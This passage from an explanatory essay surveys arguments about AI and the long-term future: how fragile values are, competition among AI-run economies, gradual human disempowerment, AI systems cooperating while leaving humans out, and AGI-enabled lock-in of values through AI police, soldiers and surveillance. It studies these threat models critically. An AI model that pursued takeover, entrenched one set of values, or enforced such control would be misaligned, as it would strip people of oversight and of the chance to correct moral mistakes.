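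The argument relies on a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people aim at it. Two sets of values can favor the same choices in ordinary cases and different choices in extreme ones. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco area. It doesn't matter which line you take from Balboa Park to West Oakland, but if you stay on, you could end up in Richmond or in Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, utilitarians and religious believers agree that we should give to charity and not rob the poor, but with unlimited power a utilitarian might fill the universe with drugged rats, and a believer might fill it with choirs.

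This reasoning applies to people as well as machines. Carlsmith has friends who see nothing wrong with repeating the best experience forever, or with living in a convincing simulation. If they would still think so on reflection, then by Yudkowsky's standard they are paperclippers. Even two people who want to fill the universe with pleasure might settle on slightly different kinds, and each might think the other's kind worthless. Selfish people differ more obviously, since each wants good things for themselves.

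People might come to agree after enough reflection. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended properly. Moral realists have some reason to hope for it. Yudkowsky has less reason to. He argues that an AI system that reflects could end up with almost any goals, because evidence can correct its false beliefs but not its goals. Human reflection seems to have the same problem, although people at least start with more similar values.

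The last step applies the argument to oneself. Reading a book, falling in love or even having a bout of indigestion may permanently change a person's values slightly. If small differences in values are enough to ruin the future, she should trust nobody with it except herself as she is now. The young nobleman in Parfit's story reasoned somewhat like this when he took precautions against his own middle age. But the most his older self could do was keep some land, and a landlord with slightly different ideals doesn't destroy everything of value in Russia.

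Carlsmith doesn't accept the conclusion. He thinks many people with unlimited power would create a future far better than one full of paperclips, and that asking what someone would do with such power is a bad way to judge them. People have never had identical goals, and they live together partly because laws, rivals and shared norms prevent any one of them from remaking the world. He suggests that alignment is therefore partly a problem about the balance of power. But a balance among AI systems with different goals wouldn't be enough if none of those goals included human welfare.

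### Whether the argument condemns population growth

Matthew Barnett, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, argued that if adding powerful agents with different values is bad for us, then so is every birth, because other humans also have different values and each new person reduces our share of power. But he doubted that he would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion, even though he would have more relative power. More people make more discoveries and more things to trade, so each person can be better off with a smaller share of a much larger total. He thought the same could be true of a world with 80 billion human-level agents, 90 per cent of them AI systems. He made an exception for AI systems that were warlike, cut off from our culture or likely to unite against humans.

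One reply was that a newborn child is the wrong comparison, because the argument for fragility concerns an agent that gains control of everything and pushes its goal to the limit, which a newborn will never be able to do. In ordinary life people's interests overlap heavily, and hardly anyone wants to remove the oxygen from the air. This answers Barnett if AI systems will have the power to take control of everything, which he doesn't assume.

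The same reader added that most people intrinsically care about one another. Perhaps 1 per cent deal with others purely for advantage, and they already do a lot of damage. It would be very bad if all population growth consisted of such people. Barnett answered that most economic life already runs on self-interest. A selfish baker still sells bread and keeps his promises because he will need customers tomorrow. Like Hanson's reliance on law, this answer offers little reassurance about an agent powerful enough to need neither customers nor a good reputation.

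Even a little concern for others can matter a great deal. In the earlier example of five goods that multiply, if our successors see no value in the fifth good or in our getting what we want, they spend nothing on it, and by our standards the future is worthless. If they instead give our score a tenth of the weight they give their own, they spend about 0.06 of their ten units on the fifth good, which gives us 26 per cent of the most we could have had. They need to care only slightly that we would miss novelty, even if they neither share nor understand our taste for it.

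## Competition among AI-run economies and the values that survive it

Successors who gave our wishes a tenth of the weight of their own would leave us a lot, as long as they kept caring. But helping others uses resources, and rivals who keep those resources for themselves can grow faster. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how this kind of competition could produce a rich and brilliant civilisation without any conscious beings.

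In his first scenario, people upload their minds to computers, like Hanson's ems, and make copies. Engineers then learn to take minds apart and connect modules from different ones. An upload with accounts to do can hire an arithmetic module that does them better than she can. Later she hires a module to put her thoughts into words, and another to read her goals and manage her life accordingly. Some uploads choose to go on doing these things themselves, but they are less efficient, and competition gradually eliminates them. Eventually only specialised modules remain, trading services with one another. The economy thrives, but nothing in it is conscious or enjoys anything.

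In his second scenario, the minds stay conscious but never stop working. People enjoy humour, art, dancing and friendship because these helped their ancestors to survive and find mates. A good dancer, for example, shows good health in a way that is hard to fake. Minds that can prove their quality by letting others inspect their code have no such reason to dance. Selection might then favour endless drudgery even if it raised output only slightly.

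Either result could come about without anyone wanting it. Selection favours whatever leaves more copies, and we have our pleasures because they coincided with leaving more copies in the past. The first scenario also requires that a module using fewer resources could do everything consciousness does, which may be false.

### What half a point of growth does

Suppose people with humane values hold 99 per cent of the world's resources. Everyone earns 5 per cent a year, but the humane holders spend a tenth of their earnings on things that bring in nothing, such as concerts and care for the old. Their wealth grows at 4.5 per cent a year and everyone else's at 5 per cent. With continuous growth, they are down to half of all resources after

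t = ln(99) / 0.005 ≈ 920 years

Hanson thinks AI might make the economy grow fifty times faster. If it does, and the humane holders still spend a tenth of their earnings, the gap is 25 percentage points, and their share falls to half in about 18 years.

| Share left to the humane holders | Years with a gap of half a point | Years with a gap of 25 points |
|---|---|---|
| 91% | 460 | 9 |
| 50% | 920 | 18 |
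| 10% | 1,360 | 27 |
| 1% | 1,840 | 37 |

When half the time to an even split has passed, they have lost less than a tenth of what they had, so the danger is easy to miss while they still have the power to act.

The example makes the large assumption that growth can continue until the shares are equal. By then the humane holders' wealth has multiplied by about 10¹⁸, but the Sun gives off only about 2 × 10¹³ times as much energy as humanity now uses. If wealth grew in step with energy use, the humane holders would still have about three-quarters of all wealth when the Sun's whole output was in use. A small difference in saving therefore matters less than the table suggests, unless competition continues over resources that have stopped growing.

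Bostrom's remedy is a singleton, his term for a single decision-making power at the top of the world order. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a dominant AI system. It could change which ways of living are economically rewarded without planning everyone's life. In the example, a tax that took half a percentage point a year from the faster growers would keep the shares at their starting levels. But the tax would have to apply everywhere, or the faster growers would move to places without it. Its supporters would also have to impose it while they still had enough power.

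### Copying the winner's strategy

The humane holders could instead skip the concerts for now. If they save everything, they grow at 5 per cent like everyone else, keep their 99 per cent and can hold the concerts when the competition is over.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano considers the same starting shares, with unaligned AI systems controlling 1 per cent of the world's resources and people controlling the rest. Jessica Taylor, another AI researcher, had argued that the people could divide into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI systems. By symmetry, each of the hundred players should end up with the same amount, which leaves people with 99 per cent. The argument works only if people have an equivalent of every strategy the AI systems could use to gain lasting influence.

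The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a method that always wins, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method, and an extra mark never hurts. Outside games, copying means gathering money, computers and other resources that people can later use for whatever they decide they want.

Patience preserves values only if the values of the people, institutions or AI systems that are waiting don't drift in the meantime. Someone who gives up music for nine centuries to protect its future may find that she no longer cares about music.

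### Where copying fails

In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith assumes that machines will eventually outcompete human workers. But the values that direct work can belong to someone other than the worker. Parents who can't fight can still hire a guard to protect their children. AI systems could likewise earn money, or even fight wars, for people who could do neither.

He then separates two problems that people often confuse. In an arms race, both sides would rather spend less on weapons, so both gain if they can make a credible agreement. In other kinds of competition, the winner would refuse to agree. His main example is a civilisation of "locusts", which want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose that burning up a galaxy lets a fleet travel 1 per cent faster to the next one. Even a paperclip maximiser wouldn't burn it, because it needs the galaxy for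 paperclips. The locusts would, and no treaty could offer them anything they'd prefer.

*Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012) describes a competition for the stars between Locusts, which just spread, and "Eudaimonians", who want to fill the stars with happy lives. It argues that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, since they could also expand at close to the greatest possible speed.

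Some geometry shows how close they would need to be. If two civilisations expand at constant speeds, the slower one gets to places first only inside a sphere. The sphere's width is roughly the distance between the two starting points divided by the faster one's proportional lead. If they start 1,000 light years apart and the Locusts are 1 per cent faster, the Eudaimonians get a region about 100,000 light years across, roughly the width of the Milky Way. The Locusts get everything else. If the lead is one part in a billion, the sphere is much larger than the part of the universe anyone could reach, and the two divide that part almost equally. (This ignores fighting and the expansion of space.)

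Fighting could change the result in either direction. One reader of Carlsmith's transcript thought defenders were about 80 per cent likely to have the advantage in space, and estimated that leaving locusts alone would lose about a fifth of the future's value in expectation. Carlsmith is wary of confident claims about space warfare.

His other examples don't require such strange opponents:

- Good agents may refuse to lie, cheat or steal.
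- The winning strategy may itself require suffering or tyranny.
- People who care about fragile human bodies have to defend them.
- Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion.
- Agents who never stop to ask whether they are doing wrong may act sooner.

Caring about value drift can be a handicap too. An agent that wants its successors to share its values has to check them, limit how far they can change and perhaps avoid making copies it can't supervise. A rival that is happy for any successor to have power avoids that expense. If checking costs the first agent a tenth of its earnings, the result is the growth gap shown in the table. The young nobleman had only one successor to worry about, but a civilisation that redesigns its AI systems every month would have to worry all the time.

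Carlsmith admits that he is choosing opponents that make his point, and that nobody has to beat every imaginable set of values. Competitiveness also depends on the environment, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. Selection could still move ordinary agents some way towards the locusts. A firm may start out seeking profit for its owners and end up pursuing growth for its own sake, and if such firms grow faster, they will become more common.

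A locust world might still contain conscious minds. Locusts have to build spaceships and solve new problems, which takes intelligence. If any mind that can model itself is conscious, such a world would contain a great deal of consciousness, and perhaps more variety than a universe of paperclips. Carlsmith doubts that beauty would survive as well, since things can be efficient without being very beautiful, as missiles are. Kindness to the weak seems equally at risk, because the strong gain so little from it.

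Preventing this could mean banning the creation of locust-like agents, or limiting reproduction, weapons and settlement in space. Carlsmith compares such prevention to Cronus swallowing his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. A power strong enough to enforce these limits could become a tyranny, or protect incumbents from anyone with a better idea. He still concludes that the best futures would probably need considerable constraint, at least on locust-like agents. This is close to Bostrom's remedy, though Carlsmith fears it more than Bostrom does.

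### Institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower danger that doesn't require war. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they depended on people to function.

Firms need workers, and the wages they pay make those workers customers worth pleasing. If machines do the work, most people's wages shrink and firms have less reason to make what they want. Culture has depended on people to create it and pass it on, so a movement that ruined its followers tended to run out of people to spread it. AI systems that write, recommend and talk to one another could spread ideas without that limit. Governments have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can strike, resign or refuse to shoot. A government that is funded by taxes on AI companies and uses machines as police needs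 much less cooperation from its citizens.

These changes would reinforce one another. People who lose income have less to spend on campaigns and lawyers, and a government that no longer fears them has less reason to restore their income. Each step could be sensible for whoever takes it. A company that keeps human managers on principle loses customers to one that doesn't, and a minister who bans AI advisers has to negotiate with ministers who use them.

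One objection is that people would still own the machines. If AI systems do what their owners want, an owner can ask hers whether she is about to lose control and get a truthful answer. Shareholders who never work again can go on spending, so firms will go on pleasing them. This is strategy-stealing applied to ordinary life, and it is a good answer for people who own a lot but a weaker one for those who live on wages. Ownership also lasts only as long as courts and police protect it. Carlsmith also notes that markets satisfy preferences in proportion to the money behind them, so two AI systems, one pursuing staples and the other paperclips, could trade in a flourishing market with no people in it.

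Another objection is that states already look after many people whose work they don't need, such as the very old. But the old can vote, and they have children who work. Countries that rely on oil revenue are a closer comparison, because their governments don't need to tax their citizens much. Many are autocracies, but Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil, has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive the loss of their economic basis, at least for a few decades, in a small country that still needs its citizens for nearly everything except revenue.

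The argument's main weakness is that it lacks estimates of how much human work an economy must lose before elections stop mattering, and of how fast voters could respond. Carlsmith thinks the worry is clearest when stated as the possibility that good values will still be a competitive disadvantage after researchers have solved alignment. That version is easier to test, since one can ask how much of a disadvantage any particular value is and who would gain by dropping it.

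### The case that competition produces good values

Beren Millidge (2026) argues in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* that fierce competition for scarce resources produced human beings and everything they value. He therefore thinks there is a mistake in any theory that implies such competition destroys all value.

His first example is plankton. There are a great many kinds, even though they compete hard for sunlight and nutrients in an ocean with few separate niches, where we might expect one kind to replace all the others. When one kind becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, which reduces its advantage. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. It gives some reason to expect variety among competing AI systems. But variety alone is little comfort, because those systems might value nothing, as is presumably true of plankton.

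Competition among animals that live in groups favours those that cooperate. Affection helps them keep allies, and play and curiosity lead them to explore. Anger and envy make them punish anyone who takes too much. Millidge sees duty, justice and liberalism as later inventions that let much larger groups work together. AI systems that face the same problems might invent something similar, much as eyes evolved separately in squid and vertebrates.

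He has a low opinion of slack, the freedom to do things that don't help one survive. He argues that most departures from what works are bad, so a population with slack drifts into strange habits, many of which it doesn't value. Hanson says much the same about rich societies with few children. But slack has also made possible things we admire, such as Britain's campaign against the slave trade.

Millidge lists conditions under which competition produces cooperative values, and considers whether AI systems would meet them.

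| Condition | What might happen among AI systems |
|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | One system may become stronger than all the others together |
| Gains from trade | Systems that each want one thing may have little to offer one another |
| Cheating is possible, and others can punish it | Systems may read each other's minds, so that nobody can cheat and norms against it lose their purpose |
| Memory and reputation | AI systems could remember far more than people do |
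| Good communication | AI systems could exchange thoughts directly |
| Limited computing power | Systems may calculate in every case whether to cheat, instead of following a rule |

A standard game shows why reputation and power matter. In each round, two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets nothing. After each round, the players meet again with probability p, and a player who has been cheated never cooperates again. Cooperating throughout earns 3/(1 − p) points on average, while cheating from the start earns 5 + p/(1 − p), so cooperating earns more when p is above one half. If p is 0.9, cooperating earns 30 points and cheating earns 14.

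Suppose one player has become so strong that it can make 4 points a round without the other's help. Cheating then earns it 5 + 4p/(1 − p), which is 41 points when p is 0.9, while cooperation still earns only 30. More memory or communication won't make cooperation the better choice, because the weaker player can punish cheating only by withdrawing help that the stronger one no longer needs. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people could end up in the weaker player's position while AI systems continued to cooperate with each other.

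Several readers of the talk on LessWrong raised this possibility. One argued, much as Christiano did about an automated PepsiCo, that corporations keep agreements but a world containing only corporations would be dead. Another argued that our habit of cooperating even when it isn't in our interest also makes us easy to exploit, so people might not last long enough to share in the benefits.

A deeper objection from the same discussion is that strategic cooperation isn't friendship. A child learns to ask her parents for a lift, then stops once she can drive. Clever agents could likewise stop cooperating when it was no longer useful. Friendship is valuable because friends care about each other for their own sake, and this reader saw no reason to expect such care from AI systems that can work out when helping benefits them. Evolution may have given us real affection because our ancestors couldn't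 work this out. Millidge concedes much of this in his last condition, since he expects that agents with enough computing power would have no values in the sense moral philosophers mean.

Millidge is more hopeful about AI systems that merge, because he thinks a growing super-mind would have to offer values that many others could accept, or they wouldn't join it. A reader answered that it would only have to offer them a share of its effort. A mind that wants paperclips could absorb one that wants staples by devoting 1 per cent of its effort to staples, and both might gain. A merger of this kind preserves the values of whoever has something to bargain with. It may also be unstable, because parts of the super-mind could begin reproducing for themselves, which Millidge compares to cancer. Bostrom's singleton would have the same problem, since competition can restart inside it.

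The two sides in the LessWrong debate were closer than they first seemed. One critic said that no natural force, whether competition or slack, systematically produces goodness. Millidge mostly agreed. He argued that competition can produce goodness and did so in our case, but he accepted that the next round of cooperation might leave humans out. Our case is enough to refute the view that competition must destroy everything of value, but it gives us little reason to rely on competition.

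### Values as substitutes for natural selection

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the systems theorist Heylighen (2026) explains in more detail how selection could build up a rich set of values. An animal that spits out bitter berries avoids many poisons. Its sense of taste stands in for natural selection by rejecting the berries before they can kill the animal. Heylighen calls such mechanisms "vicarious selectors", a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell, and counts pain, curiosity, attachment and social norms among them. Any of them can fail, as taste does when a poisonous fruit is sweet. But selection weeds out animals that keep making the same mistake, and over time it adds new selectors that correct the old ones. This process produces many partly independent values, which is some evidence against Bostrom's picture of competition reducing everything to output.

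Heylighen, however, thinks that selection promotes selfishness and that it explains pecking orders, coups and wars. He is not very worried about AI because nobody has bred it to survive. Developers and users select systems for usefulness, which makes them submissive and often sycophantic. He concludes that they have no drive to dominate anyone.

This may be a fair description of a chatbot whose owner pays to run it, but it is much less reassuring about an economy in which AI systems must cover their own costs and the unprofitable ones disappear. He says organisms came to want power through roughly that process. *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't depend on AI systems wanting power, since perfectly obedient ones could still make human workers unnecessary.

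Heylighen ties feeling to the condition of a system that has to keep itself going and might fail. If he is right, today's AI systems feel nothing, but ones that had to compete for survival might begin to. Bostrom's empty economy would then contain beings that feel, though constant struggle might make their lives unpleasant.

### Whether any generation has chosen its future

Much of this debate assumes that people now control the future and could lose that control. Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, doubts they ever had it. Nobody decided ten thousand years ago that farming would replace foraging, or that states, slavery and epidemics would follow. He thinks no generation really gets to choose what comes next as long as competition or random drift is strong.

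He therefore suggests replacing the fear of "losing control" with more specific fears: that even the most powerful people might have unusually little influence over their own lives, that future people might be unusually dissatisfied with their world, or that humanity might miss a rare chance to coordinate and settle some things permanently. All of these could happen even if AI systems do roughly what their users want. After the Second World War, the United States proposed international control of nuclear weapons in the Baruch Plan, which failed for political rather than technical reasons.

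Garfinkel also gives value drift a smaller role in history than most people in this debate do. He guesses that societies in 1000 AD would have differed less than half as much from those in 10,000 BC if technology and the economy had stood still. He thinks farming changed people's values more than new values led people to farm. A reader objected that vegetarianism has been far more common in India than in southern China for centuries, although the two have similar climates and crops. Garfinkel agreed that such differences can be important and last a long time, but thought technology mattered more over very long periods. He added that random drift could matter more in future if selection became much weaker.

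Garfinkel accepts that AI could lead to a future much worse by our values than farming was by the foragers' values, but he argues that a future can be worse without being any less chosen. One reply was that humanity might have had the potential to take control, even if it never used it, and that AI could permanently remove that potential. This is close to Garfinkel's fear of a missed chance, though he notes that missing it would be bad only if the people who took it would have chosen something better than what would have happened anyway.

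## Using AI to fix values permanently

Garfinkel's fear of a missed chance assumes that people could settle some things permanently. So far, nobody has. Parfit's nobleman relied on his wife to resist his older self, and rulers have relied on heirs, judges and soldiers, who all have opinions of their own. Everyday chatbots may fix some values by accident, but people who used AI to do this deliberately might do it far more thoroughly.

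### How it would work

The fullest account is *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to preserve almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, but they don't claim that anyone will do it. AGI here means AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.

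Under one definition, a feature of the future is locked in once the range of ways it might plausibly turn out has shrunk a great deal. Change can still be possible. For example, if a dictator could free his subjects but never will, their subjection is locked in.

Storing values is the easiest part of fixing them permanently. Values change as parents pass them to children, and a written text doesn't cover questions its writers never considered. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about embryo research. But an AI system that had learned a founder's views in detail, or a software copy of the founder's brain, could answer new questions. Digital copies also needn't decay, because comparing them can reveal and correct errors. If each copy of a file has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting a particular digit wrong, a majority vote among three copies cuts the chance of error to about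 3 in 10,000, and a vote among five cuts it to about 1 in 100,000. Copies on different continents would also survive a local fire or earthquake.

An intact copy still has to apply old values to new situations, and learning about those situations may change the copy. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting fresh copies of the original for every important decision. The copies could hear the evidence in different orders and compare their conclusions. Systems that need long experience, such as AI engineers, would work under supervisors that had learned less and so had less chance to drift. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill compares consulting such copies to the Supreme Court summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant.

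AI systems would also enforce the values. The next table lists things that have ended regimes or changed their values, and how an AI-run institution might avoid each one.

| Source of change | Example | What might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign powers | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | A world government, or one power without rivals |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed course in the Soviet Union and China | AI officials, or an end to human ageing |
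| New technology | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | A lead too large for any invention to overturn |
| Rebellion | Soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd | AI soldiers and police that share the regime's goals |

Ageing may limit dictators' rule less than it seems, since an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without it. AI police might do more to keep a regime in power. Finnveden and colleagues think a rich enough institution could afford one AI watcher for every person, but probably wouldn't need so many, because it would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or founding rival colonies in space. It could let people say almost anything, because no speech would win over its AI soldiers.

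Finnveden and colleagues assume that AGI exists, that one institution already has uncontested military and economic power, and that its builders can give AI systems the goals they intend. They think this last task is easier here than usual, because human-level systems would be enough and an institution without rivals could use slow, wasteful methods. They are less sure that a system's goals would stay the same while it learned. Majority votes among copies remove random errors, but if every copy reacts to a new argument in the same unforeseen way, the vote will be unanimous and still go against what the founders intended.

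As a last resort, Finnveden and colleagues say, the institution could keep its AI systems away from any idea that unsettled them, and could stop philosophy or even technological progress altogether. Stagnation makes it fairly plausible that the institution's values would last a million years on Earth, but it also prevents anyone from finding out whether those values were right. Finnveden and colleagues allow that institutions that keep doing philosophy might all converge on similar values, in which case only institutions that stopped could keep different ones.

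### Whether this century could settle it

MacAskill describes several other routes to lasting influence:

- A ruler could live for ever, biologically or as software. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.
- People could choose their successors' values, whether those successors are children or AI systems. A dictator's subjects would then support him sincerely, and he wouldn't need to spy on them.
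- People could edit their own minds. A zealot might make himself unable to doubt his religion, and social pressure might lead ordinary people to make some of their moral reactions unshakeable.
- If star systems are easy to defend, whoever settles them first could keep them indefinitely.

Competition for space could begin within the solar system. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company with a temporary lead could seize unclaimed resources there. These could provide about a billion times the energy of the sunlight that reaches Earth, enough to make that lead permanent without a war.

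Even a short period of secure power could become permanent. MacAskill imagines a world government that is secure for 10 years, uses that time to secure itself for another 20, then uses those 20 to secure 40 more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether a government reaches it depends on how fast its risk of losing power falls. If the risk is 10 per cent in the first term and halves with each later term, the government has an 81 per cent chance of lasting for ever. If the risk stays at 10 per cent a term, the government has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten terms and will eventually lose power.

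MacAskill thinks this could begin soon. In 2025, he cited a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus that gave a 77 per cent chance of AGI by 2045. He expects AGI to speed up technology so much that even a small lead could become decisive. Leaders would want surveillance to protect themselves from the upheaval, and longer lives would give them a selfish reason to keep it. He estimates that this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the future might be, mostly through events other than extinction or AI takeover.

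The usual objection is that the effects of present actions will fade over time, as nearly all past effects have. MacAskill replies that history may be like a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always comes to rest. Friction stops the ball, but death, rivalry and invention keep history moving, so the strength of the comparison depends on his case that they will stop doing so.

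MacAskill's historical examples are also mixed. Between 1209 and 1229, a crusade killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of an unorthodox Christian sect, and the sect was gone from Europe by 1350. In England, Mary I burned Protestants, and a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Catholic Mass. The English case shows that rulers try to entrench their values, as he says, but that a single succession can undo their work.

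In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky (2021) named lock-in as a weak point in his own argument that this century may be the most important in history, partly because no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* later supplied one, but it leaves open whether people would choose lock-in. It accepts that almost nobody may want an institution that they couldn't change if they changed their minds, but answers that a society with some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will eventually enter one. If that chance were 0.1 per cent a year, it would amount to 63 per cent over a thousand years but less than 10 per cent over a century, so the argument gives more reason to expect lock-in eventually than to expect it soon.

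Someone who wants to improve the future also has to know which lasting effects would be good and how to bring them about. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* finds MacAskill's arguments surprisingly robust, but expects many of the actions he proposes to have no effect or an unintended one.

### If someone had done it in 1700

Suppose European governments had had this technology in 1700 and used it to fix the values of the day. The slave trade was lawful and respectable then, and a husband controlled most of his wife's property. Edinburgh had hanged a student for blasphemy in 1697. The campaign that ended the British slave trade needed an American revolution, a restless religious minority and a Parliament that could be persuaded. With AI soldiers and judges in place, the revolution would have failed and the petitions would have made no difference.

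Some errors of 1700 rested on false beliefs, which new information might have corrected. A judge who defended slavery on the ground that slaves were captives from just wars might have given up that defence after learning how traders really got them. But the safeguards against drift could have blocked further progress. One test in *AGI and Lock-in* is whether less-informed copies of a mind would reject a better-informed copy's conclusions after hearing a summary of them. A copy that had come to think all slavery wrong could easily fail that test, and its supervisors would reset it. They couldn't use the test to tell corruption from moral learning, since both lead a mind to conclusions that its earlier self would have refused.

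Designing later generations would have removed another way for values to change. The physicist Max Planck thought that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones replace them. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may work the same way. If so, moral progress would end once each generation could choose the moral views of the next.

The scheme would have been a success by the values of the governments in 1700. Later generations would have approved of it too, because they would have been shaped to approve. But it would have been a catastrophe for the slaves, whose values nobody had asked about. Anyone who permanently fixed today's values would likewise preserve every moral error people now hold. Nobody can list all of these errors, but some may already be visible. Eating meat may be one, if Brown is right that people do it although they know it involves cruelty.

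Fixing today's values would also preserve the ban on slavery, which further drift might undo. The best reason to leave values open is that a society can then reverse bad changes and correct old mistakes that fixing its values would make permanent. This reason is weaker if someone else might fix worse values first. Finnveden and colleagues think some kind of stability may be necessary to prevent that.

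### Lewis on power over later generations

Anyone who fixed values in this way would be choosing for people who had no say. C. S. Lewis, a literary scholar and Christian writer, made this objection in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is the power of some people over others. For example, the owner of an aeroplane can refuse to carry you, and someone else can use one to bomb you.

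Lewis extended the argument to later generations. If one generation could choose what its descendants wanted, he argued, they would be weaker even with the wonderful machines it gave them, because it would already have decided how they would use those machines. Even within that generation, a few hundred planners, whom Lewis called the Conditioners, would make the choice for everyone.

Adults have always tried to shape children. Locke wanted them to wear leaky shoes and not take to poetry, and Lewis was grateful that real mothers and children had been too stubborn for such schemes to work. He thought the Conditioners would differ from earlier teachers because their methods would work and they would stand outside the morality they taught. A Roman father who taught his son that it was sweet to die for one's country believed it and lived by it himself. Lewis compared a planner who instils the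 same belief because it is useful to a poultry-keeper raising chicks for his own purposes.

In *On the abolition of man*, Carlsmith (2024) argues that Lewis's idea of tyranny is too broad. Lewis held that without a belief in objective values, all rule is tyranny. If there are no such values, his argument implies that ordinary parents are tyrants too, because they have to help form the values of a small child who doesn't yet have settled ones for them to respect.

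Carlsmith also denies that choosing someone's values takes away their freedom. Suppose you create Bob, who loves joy, because you know that he will use a powerful machine to make joy rather than paperclips. Nobody threatens or restrains him, and he can think for as long as he likes before doing what he most wants. Your choice caused his values, but everyone's values have a cause, and Bob is no less free because his were chosen by you.

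This is a good defence of creating Bob, but not of fixing his values. If Bob began to doubt that joy matters most, a supervisor who reset him or hid the argument that caused his doubt would be interfering with somebody who already existed. Schemes to fix values permanently depend on such interference whenever a mind's values start to drift. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that their methods would raise severe ethical problems if applied to human minds, and perhaps to AI systems too.

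Carlsmith also accepts part of Lewis's point about numbers. Even if everyone now alive voted on the values of the future, they would be a tiny minority of the people affected. If the world's population stayed at eight billion for a million years and people lived to 80, today's voters would be one in 12,500 of the people who lived in that time.

### Deciding now or waiting

A generation able to make a permanent choice could leave that choice to a later generation, which would know more but might have different values. A government faces a smaller version of this problem if waiting for more research would help it choose a better climate investment, but it may lose the next election to a party that doesn't care about the climate.

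A simple economic model quantifies the trade-off. Each of five successive generations can make an irreversible decision or leave it to the next, except the fifth, which must decide. Every generation wants a decision that fits both the facts and its own values, and the loss quadruples when the mismatch doubles. In this example, each generation of delay reduces the loss from ignorance by 7 points. Values move one step per generation, and the loss from changed values is 2 points times the square of the number of steps. The table shows the results as the first generation would judge them.

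| Who decides | Loss from ignorance | Loss from changed values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| Second | 21 | 2 | 23 |
| Third | 14 | 8 | 22 |
| Fourth | 7 | 18 | 25 |
| Fifth | 0 | 32 | 32 |

The first generation would prefer the third to decide. If values changed twice as fast, the losses from changed values would be four times as large. Waiting even one generation would then lead to a total loss of 29, so deciding now would be better.

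With the original numbers, waiting would be better, but the first generation can't make the third one decide. By its own values, the third would lose 14 if it decided and only 8 if it left the decision to the fifth. So it would pass the decision on, and the second and fourth would do the same. The first generation can therefore either decide now and lose 28 or leave the decision to the fifth and lose 32, so it decides now. Yet every generation would have lost less if the third had decided. The fifth, for example, would have lost 22 instead of 60.

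A coordinator could solve this by binding the third generation to decide or by paying it at least 6 points to do so. Payments between generations are awkward because they usually require early generations to borrow and later ones to repay. AI might make binding promises easier. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that parties who distrust one another could jointly build AI systems to enforce a compromise. A narrow commitment about who decides and when could then prevent an early decision about everything.

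The results change if values fluctuate around a fixed average instead of moving steadily. A generation with ordinary values has little to fear from its successors and can wait. A generation of fanatics expects its successors to return to ordinary values, so it has the most to gain from making permanent decisions immediately. Without a coordinator, the people with the most unusual values would tend to make those decisions.

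The model treats all values as equally valid and has no place for moral progress, so a slave trader in 1700 would count his descendants' abolitionism as a pure loss. If people would endorse some of the coming changes on reflection, the loss from changed values is smaller than it seems, and waiting looks better. The result also depends on the penalty for large misses. If losses grew in proportion to the size of the miss, the first generation would want either to decide immediately or to wait until the end.

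### Fixing only a few things

People can also fix a few rules and leave the rest open, as many constitutions try to do. Germany's constitution of 1949 forbids any amendment that would affect the principles of human dignity and democracy. The US Constitution of 1787 allows most amendments with broad enough support, but it originally made three exceptions. No state could lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, and no amendment before 1808 could let Congress ban the import of slaves or change a limit on direct taxes. Congress banned slave imports from the first day it could. The Senate rule has no end date, and Wyoming, with fewer than 600,000 people, still has as many senators as California, with about 39 million.

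MacAskill thinks the American founders may turn out to have fixed some of their values for a very long time. This could happen if the United States wins the race to build superintelligent AI and uses it to enforce institutions based on liberal ideas. He points out that these ideas have already lasted more than 250 years in modified form. But the modifications included ending slavery and giving women the vote. Madison owned slaves, and a court that had to consult his views might have resisted both changes. Entrenched texts have often done less harm than they could have because living people interpret them, and AI that interpreted them faithfully would remove that protection.

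Finnveden and colleagues find it plausible that a good institution would resist all change except from a few sources that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. Such an institution might permanently ban weapons that could destroy civilisation, and ban anyone from locking in anything else. But even rules meant to keep the future open can go wrong. For example, giving everyone an equal vote would be a poor safeguard if one person could make a million copies of herself before an election.

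MacAskill warns that a few minimal moral norms could also lead, step by step, to a much more complete lock-in. An expiry date, like the one on the protection of slave imports, limits the damage from a mistaken rule. But it works only if the people in power when the date arrives can't extend the rule by themselves.

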